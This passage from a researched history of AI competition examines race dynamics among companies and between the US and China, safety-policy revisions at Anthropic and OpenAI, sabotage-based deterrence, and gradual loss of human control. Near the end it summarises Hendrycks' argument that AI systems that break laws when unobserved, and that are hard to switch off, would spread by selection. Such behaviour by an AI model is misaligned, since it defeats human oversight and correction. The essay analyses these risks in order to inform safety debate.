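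In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains one point by rushing, whatever its rival does. If customers, recruits and lawmakers rewarded careful firms with more than one point, being careful would become the better choice, even if the rival rushed. The theory is that a careful firm that succeeds can create such rewards by its example.

Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would adopt stricter safeguards before going further. For instance, a model that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons would need filters to block such requests and better protection against theft.

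Other companies did publish similar policies. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months", though DeepMind did not publish its policy until May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organisation METR, found many shared features, such as plans for internal and external oversight. Anthropic also says some companies have installed filters like its own to stop their models from helping with biological weapons.

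Similar policies do not prove that competition produced them. Dubach points out that companies facing the same problem may have developed the same answer independently. The policies also had a common source in METR, which had helped devise the idea and pitched it in 2023. Governments played a part too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and more than half of the 12 companies the report counts announced theirs in 2025. Showing that the race to the top was working would require an example of a company that adopted a burdensome safeguard because a rival had gained customers or staff by having it.

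The companies have also not adopted many of each other's good ideas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some companies' commitments for an emergency include deleting a dangerous model, while others include only pausing its development.

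A good score on paper does not guarantee good conduct either. The 2025 report cites a study which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking the origin of AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Customers and journalists can see a watermark but cannot easily inspect a company's security, so companies competing for reputation would have more reason to add watermarks than to improve security.

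*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition improves some kinds of safety, because customers complain about unreliable models and companies hurry to fix them. It objects that this pressure does not ensure that every developer acts safely. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Such a delay matters little for a product feature, but if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the slowest company to adopt a safeguard determines the risk.

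Anthropic's policy did change the company's own conduct. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later revision, describes the work required to filter out weapons requests. Engineers had to fit the filters into every system that served the models, busy departments had to cooperate, and customers complained when the filters blocked harmless questions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a written policy that everyone had to meet, though he is less sure that this particular goal deserved so much effort.

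### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The revised policy requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that could significantly increase an existing danger, such as the making of biological weapons. If a rival released such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm the rival's release, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it would also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

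OpenAI's reason was that a rival's careless release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This makes some sense, because if anyone can get dangerous instructions from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give them, and its refusals still inconvenience honest users.

This reasoning becomes dangerous when several companies follow it. Suppose that a careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 5 per cent, and four other companies then relax their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point each. Each company can say that its addition is small compared with the existing 5 per cent, but together they add 2 points, twice the original risk. A promise to stay above the least careful company also ties OpenAI's minimum to that company's conduct, when it should depend on how much protection the danger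 requires.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) noted that the company would also rely more on automated tests to speed up product development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep pace. It said that experts would still carry out slower and deeper investigations. Automated tests need not be worse than human ones, but here the speed of releases determined the time available for testing.

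The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards and decided in advance how far it might loosen them. It does not show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this as a commitment to pause development when the required protections were not ready. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures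 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

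The new policy still contains promises to delay, which depend on what competitors do and apply to models that could take over the work of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

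These rules suit an assurance game, but they contain no commitment for the case the warnings describe, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the rules do not cover.

Besides competition, Anthropic blamed the change on a political climate that had turned against regulation, and on finding that no single company could provide some of the protections it had envisaged. It cited a RAND report which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. In May 2025 it strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of helping someone make a weapon was low. More than nine months later, despite a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped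 work on such inconclusive evidence would struggle to persuade others to stop too.

Accounts from inside the company put different weight on these reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a company statement that named "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky, however, wrote that the revision was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design. He said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger level within two years. He saw no way to meet the old security requirements by then except by pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He opposed slowing down when others would not.

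He also wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the "collective action problem" in the policy. He may expect some developers to race whatever the others do, which would explain the difference. If he is right, assurances between companies would not be enough, and only enforcement could slow the race.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy if rivals did not make similar commitments, though he accepts that the company was responsible for many people believing otherwise. METR's original proposal had also allowed for a company to continue because others would not stop, but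 it required that company to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

The 2026 revision is the clearest evidence among the documents in this history that competition changed a company's decision. In it, Anthropic withdrew a written promise and gave its rivals' conduct as a reason. The withdrawn promise was a rule for future models. Anthropic committed to maintaining its existing protections and added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

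Voluntary policies had also begun to influence the law. California, New York and the European Union started to require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks of this kind, as Anthropic had hoped. In June 2026 Amodei, the leading advocate of a race to the top, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted outside testers to examine the largest models and the government to have the power to block those that posed unacceptable risks, as it can with unsafe aircraft. Three months later, he called for the whole industry to slow down.

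### Departures and shortened tests

Employees had been complaining for two years that competition was making the company less careful. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint about computing power is better evidence of changed priorities than a resignation alone, because it concerns how OpenAI divided its resources, and people leave companies for many reasons.

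In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks of AI included loss of control, that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from telling the public about risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

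The letter explains why there is so little evidence from inside companies, but it does not identify any safeguard that a company dropped to beat a rival. However, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was recklessly racing to be first.

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Some employees thought the company had failed the first test of its safety promises. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests but does not prove a competitive motive.

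In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months to examine a new OpenAI model now had days, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated tests. Both explanations may be true, but outsiders could not check whether the shorter tests were as thorough as the earlier ones.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from press reports of this kind that AI companies mostly take a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risk, and that competition is driving a race to the bottom. The reports support the narrower conclusion that launch dates limited the time for some tests at one leading company, OpenAI. None of them compares what OpenAI did with what it would have done without rivals.

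### Money in 2026

By 2026, far more money was at stake than when DeepMind's first investors backed the company. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That is up to about $740 billion in total, compared with roughly $410 billion for the same four companies in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of the spending was for AI, but data centres were the main reason for the increase.

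According to Dubach, Anthropic's revenue also grew about tenfold a year for three years, from nothing to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. Anthropic's planned share offering would give it many more owners with an interest in continued growth.

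Altman acknowledged in April 2026 that OpenAI looked "weird" for buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that many AI companies are start-ups that are losing enormous sums and quickly using up their cash. A company that may run out of money next year has little reason to spend on preventing a disaster that might come in five years, when it may no longer exist. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fierce competition may distort companies' weighing of costs and benefits in this way, and proposes that they share safety research.

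These figures show how intense the competition is and what a company might lose by waiting, but not that any company released a model too early. Large revenues could even give a company the means to be careful, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in an industry with few enough firms.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read what the others wrote, and can then change their ratings. This lets experts learn from each other's arguments without deferring to the most famous among them. Experts judged the severity only of risks they knew about, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and estimated the probability of each level of harm over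 the next five years.

The study defined competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts rated its severity at 3.49 on average, level with AI's dangerous capabilities and its use for weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the probability that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6. They gave higher probabilities to dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0) and the concentration of power (18.0).

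A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or harm to society on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. An expert might therefore have been thinking of a very expensive software failure rather than people losing control of AI. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

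Among their reasons, the experts cited race pressure and the advantage of being first as causes of the most severe risks. But when all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Some may have seen competition more as a cause of other dangers than as a danger itself. The study records what experts expect competition to do, so it cannot show that competition has already changed what a company did.

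The experts also considered a future in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent. This was a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks, which both fell to 12 per cent. The experts may think races are relatively easy to moderate. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts brief, so each expert could have imagined different policies. The scenario also assumes that companies and governments would make the effort, although competition may prevent them from doing so.

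## 2017 to 2026: Rivalry between states

A government can end a race between its own companies by making rules for all of them, but it can't make rules for another state. Many people who accept that competition makes AI companies careless therefore still oppose slowing them down, because they expect China to carry on.

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, though he added that nobody should have a monopoly. Nine years later President Trump made a similar claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Pringle (2026) quotes in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

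### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He thought AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and that companies would then run millions of copies, which might make a decade of progress in a year or less. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces, with weapons perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won with few losses. If AI fitted decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive.

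Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously, and argued that a lead protected against it because the leader could "cash in" part of the lead to get safety right. If the safety work takes six months and the rival doesn't stop, a country that starts two years ahead will still be 18 months ahead at the end, but one that starts three months ahead will be three months behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since its leading team takes more care when the gap is wider. But the gap in that model is set at random, whereas Aschenbrenner's leader would have to race to open the gap and then slow down when it was closest to winning.

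His argument holds only if the American lead is long enough to use, the prize is decisive, and China is racing or about to start. US officials have relied on similar beliefs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Senator Jim Banks warned in March 2026 that if the Chinese won, they would "seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who describes himself as one of the key people in charge of US policy on AI, said in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China came out on top. He also said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

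Bessent was talking about China pulling ahead, not about a pause. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump did reject a slowdown because of the competition with China. The claim that a pause would help only China assumes that China would carry on alone, and that its companies could keep advancing without new American models to learn from. Bessent gave a reason to doubt the second assumption. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he told Congress that Chinese firms "distill" American models, meaning they train their own models on the output of American ones. If those firms depend on distillation, an American pause would slow them too, though perhaps not by as much. Bessent also said that month that American AI companies "can slow down any time they want to", which is hard to reconcile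 with the view that any loss of speed would be a disaster.

### A lead of months

In April 2026, Bessent put the American lead over China in AI at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). By late May he was saying that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. He may have thought that new models such as Anthropic's Mythos had widened the gap, or that a few months was a substantial lead. If the April estimate was right, the United States could not have stopped for six months of safety work and stayed clearly ahead of a rival that kept going.

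*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a Peking University law professor, argues that no such lead will last. It attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This figure shows how quickly a gap can close, but it compares test scores from before 2026, so it does not show how many months behind China is now.

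Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why gaps between rivals close. Advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it, and a follower can learn from the leader's models through distillation or steal them. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A state that steals the finished model and has the skill to run and improve it could erase the leader's advantage overnight. Racing without better security may therefore speed up both sides.

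Supporters of racing can reply that a thin lead is all the more reason not to waste it. Abiri thinks a temporary gain in speed does not justify giving up lasting safety. Who is right depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI improves steadily, a three-month lead means little more than having the better product for three months. But if recursive self-improvement begins, meaning that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, the leader might use those months to get so far ahead that rivals cannot catch up.

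Abiri also argues that rules slow development less than their opponents claim. Clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, he writes, and environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" instead of destroying the car industry. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, where a firm could meet the rules by selling a better product. His argument may apply to safety tests, but not to a rule that keeps a company's best model off the market.

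Most of his argument would hold even if every AI system obeyed its owner. He expects deregulation to leave countries open to cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, and to make biological weapons easier to build after that. He raises loss of control only as a long-term risk, saying deregulation "guarantees" that states will deploy AI they cannot control. The models of AI races support the weaker claim that hurrying makes this more likely.

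### What the winner would control

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such a lead is worth having only if some person or government controls the system that provides it. An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a decisive one. A faster explosion would produce a bigger lead, but it would also leave people less time to check each new system before it built the next, so anyone would be less likely to control the result.

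This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who believed in both the explosion and the danger. But it does not prove that racing is irrational, because a government might see more danger in leaving superintelligence to its rival, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

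Some supporters of racing argue that going slowly would not help with control, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Like Fudenberg and Koh's game, it compares how capable AI is with how capable it could safely be. Developers can use tests to measure the gap, but a test result showing that AI is about to pass the safe level is useful only if the developer can stop. A country determined to win can't stop, so its tests lose much of their value.

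A country in a race also has less time for research on how to control AI. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. Extra staff could make up for some of this, but the country has reason to assign them to capabilities instead. How much the lost time matters depends on how hard AI is to control, and if that turned out to be easy, half the time might be enough.

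Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race is dangerous even if AI is easy to control. AI might learn to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that a country could hope to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing any line that both sides recognise, and faster military decisions would leave less time for a call on the hotline. They add that political responses are slow, because passing laws and reaching agreement between China and the United States take time even when AI develops quickly.

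The most recent version of the case against racing adds the risk that supporters of racing ought to worry about most, that their side might lose. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. Past arms races carried the first two risks but not the third. Because AI is harder to count than missiles, they note, two countries could each enter a war expecting to win.

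Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. They say he also assumes that the United States could then impose its terms on China or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and that the US government would care enough about AI safety to use up its lead working on it. Even if all that went well, they argue, an American monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator at home.

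They are less sure that China would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless computing would be extremely risky. An attack could become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be even more dangerous during an AI race.

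One of the remedies Rendall and colleagues propose does not depend on trust. They argue that states should share what they learn about alignment, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method that makes AI obedient also makes it a more dependable weapon, so a government that fears defeat more than an accident would have a reason to keep the method secret.

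### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about describing AI development as a race. They distinguished the dangers of this language from those of an actual race and of someone winning it. They argued that politicians who describe AI as a contest make caution look like weakness, discourage cooperation, and may start a real race by persuading other countries to compete.

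Something like this happened with missiles. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in the following years. The episode shows that a mistake about a rival can speed up an arms race, though the hostility between the two countries also drove this one.

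Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the same mechanism, and their argument depends on it more than they suggest. In a table that allows for both the dangers of racing and doubts about its prize, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country therefore no longer gains or loses by racing when its rival does not race, but it still gets one point more by racing when its rival does. If the United States could not influence China's choice and had any doubt that China would refrain from racing, racing would still be its better choice under this table.

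The result changes if American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that China races if the United States does. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 to the United States on average. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that China also holds back, so it is the better choice when that chance is above 40 per cent. American restraint therefore has to reduce the chance that China races from 90 per cent to below 60. These percentages are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the case for restraint depends on how much influence one country has over the other.

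A country's decision to hold back would depend less on what its rival does if losing control were considered worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If that pushed the value of a shared race below 0, the value assigned to being left behind, holding back would be better even against a country that was certain to race. However, a country that races alone can also lose control, which would harm the country that held back. The value of being left behind would therefore have to fall too, and holding back would be better only if two racers were more dangerous than one by a large enough margin.

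### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to stop a race without trust or a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would not try to build a superintelligence that could dominate other states, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

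Unlike the other arguments against racing, this one holds whichever danger a state fears. A government has a reason to sabotage a rival's project either to avoid being dominated, if it thinks the rival would keep control of the AI, or to survive, if it thinks the rival would lose control. The plan works only if each side believes the other would carry out the sabotage.

The main objection is that this threat may be either unconvincing or too dangerous. Covert sabotage would be the safest way to carry it out, but a government that expected sabotage would guard its project heavily, perhaps with AI systems that found and fixed weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A rival might not believe that anyone would fire missiles at a nuclear power over a computer program. If it did believe the threat, a mistaken report about what was running in a building could start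 a nuclear war. A nuclear attack or test is hard to miss, but no comparable event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also observe that sabotage becomes less effective over time. Chips and training methods keep improving, so developers will eventually need less concentrated computing power to reach the same level, leaving no single obvious target. They also worry that states under this regime would train their AI to outmanoeuvre an enemy, which might make it more inclined to seek power. They still think deterrence deserves study, because a few years' delay could be valuable and a race carries its own risk of war. They could not say whether deterrence or a race was more likely to end in nuclear escalation.

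### What China is trying to do

China's 2017 plan shows that its government wants to lead in AI, and American companies have made use of that ambition. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But a country can want the best AI industry without hurrying towards human-level AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others, which leads it to remove limits on its own developers and try to slow down those of its rivals. The United States has done at least the second of these by restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

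Some Chinese companies do aim for human-level AI. DeepSeek calls it its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of going on to superintelligence. The government's main programme, AI Plus, focuses more on getting businesses and public services to use existing AI. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way, pointing out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many leading models for anyone to download. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

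In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. This does not rule out a secret programme, which would be meant to leave few traces. The evidence is also ambiguous because a country that is behind will hurry whether it wants to win or only to catch up, just as the weaker firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Observers may not be able to tell which it wants until it draws level.

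The evidence from openness has since weakened. In July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from its top AI companies, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps. Technology that developers had already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

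China's proposed AI export controls may mean that it has begun to guard its lead in a race, but it could also be protecting its companies' trade secrets or responding to American controls. Its commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemptions leave much of China's openness in place, and nothing in the proposal makes Chinese developers work faster. The proposal shows that Beijing regards advanced AI as a strategic asset, but not that it has decided to race for superintelligence.

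In public, China has asked for international rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI to remain under human control, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two big AI powers should work together on AI development and governance. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported the statement in *美财长大放厥词* (2026).

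Bessent interpreted the offer differently, thinking there would be no talks if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he repeated that China was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead. He may be right, since the country that is behind has the most to gain from limits on the leader. But this gives the United States a reason to seek an agreement while it still leads, as well as a reason to keep leading. His explanation also casts some doubt on the belief that China would treat an American slowdown only as a chance to pull ahead.

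By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that they planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to tell each other about serious incidents, but that neither had promised to slow down. Exchanging test methods could help each side judge how careful the other is. In an assurance game that might be enough to change what they do, though these talks fall far short of inspections.

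The United States has not raced single-mindedly either. While its officials spoke of winning at all costs, it allowed Nvidia to sell highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has no consistent policy of racing. It could also be a sign that a company's wish for sales can outweigh national rivalry.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

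In June 2026 the US government restricted its own country's leading AI developer, although Vinge had claimed that governments would keep advancing AI, even if they were terrified of it, because of the advantages it brings. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had called only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

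The government did this while believing it was in a race. On 23 June, with both models still withdrawn, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). So a state that expects to compete can still hold back its best models without a treaty or a new law, and the claim that rivalry leaves states able only to accelerate AI is false.

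But the models were gone for only 19 days, between a tenth and a fifth of the lead that Bessent had estimated in April. The order took finished models away from users and did not stop companies from training new ones, so the United States may have given up some revenue without losing much ground to China. The order also relied on export controls, which exist to keep valuable technology out of foreign hands, and a government can use them to protect its lead as easily as to protect the public. Outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose guides the new system, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). No government has yet held back its own developers for months because it feared losing control of AI while a rival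 was close behind.

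## 2014 to 2026: How control could be lost without a single reckless act

People could lose control of AI even if every system did what its owner asked and every developer took care, never skipping a test or releasing a model too soon to win a race. They would hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time, each time for a good reason, until they had little influence left over the economy, culture or government. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Because it requires no malice or accident, this version of the warning depends more than any other on economic, social and political forces.

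### Traps that nobody sets

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) asked why societies keep arrangements that everyone in them dislikes. He took the name Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, from an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for systems that nobody designed or wants. His explanation was the "multipolar trap", in which competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others must follow or disappear. Eventually they have all given it up and no one has an edge.

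In one of his examples, rats on an island with plenty of food spend their time making art. They multiply until there is barely enough to eat. A sect that gives up art to search for food then loses fewer members in each generation than the others, and eventually no rat makes art. The artists die out regardless of what they think, whereas the firms in a prisoner's dilemma choose to rush.

Part of the reason life is not already this grim, Alexander argued, is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be fighting for survival, but it can't sell bad coffee to Americans or offer conditions so poor that no Ethiopian will work there. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs its workers and has no commercial reason to treat them well.

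He saw one way out, a superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to end all competition. Someone would have to solve the control problem before building it. The idea also gives anyone who trusts their own values a reason to build one first, and much the same reasoning led careful people to found AI companies.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and suggests that niceness can triumph if people are only 95 per cent selfish. But the artists among the rats could die out even if no rat were selfish. A little generosity helps when people use it to change which behaviour is rewarded. For instance, students who shun cheats make cheating less attractive even to a student with no conscience.

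### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied similar reasoning to AI systems themselves. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build a variety of models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

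Hendrycks then argued that an agent free to break the law when it won't get caught will generally outperform one that must always obey it, because it has more options. An agent built into a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that stands apart, because it is harder to switch off. Over many generations these traits would spread, and the surviving systems would be less scrupulous and harder to remove, though nobody had planned it. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning only that they spread at the expense of others.

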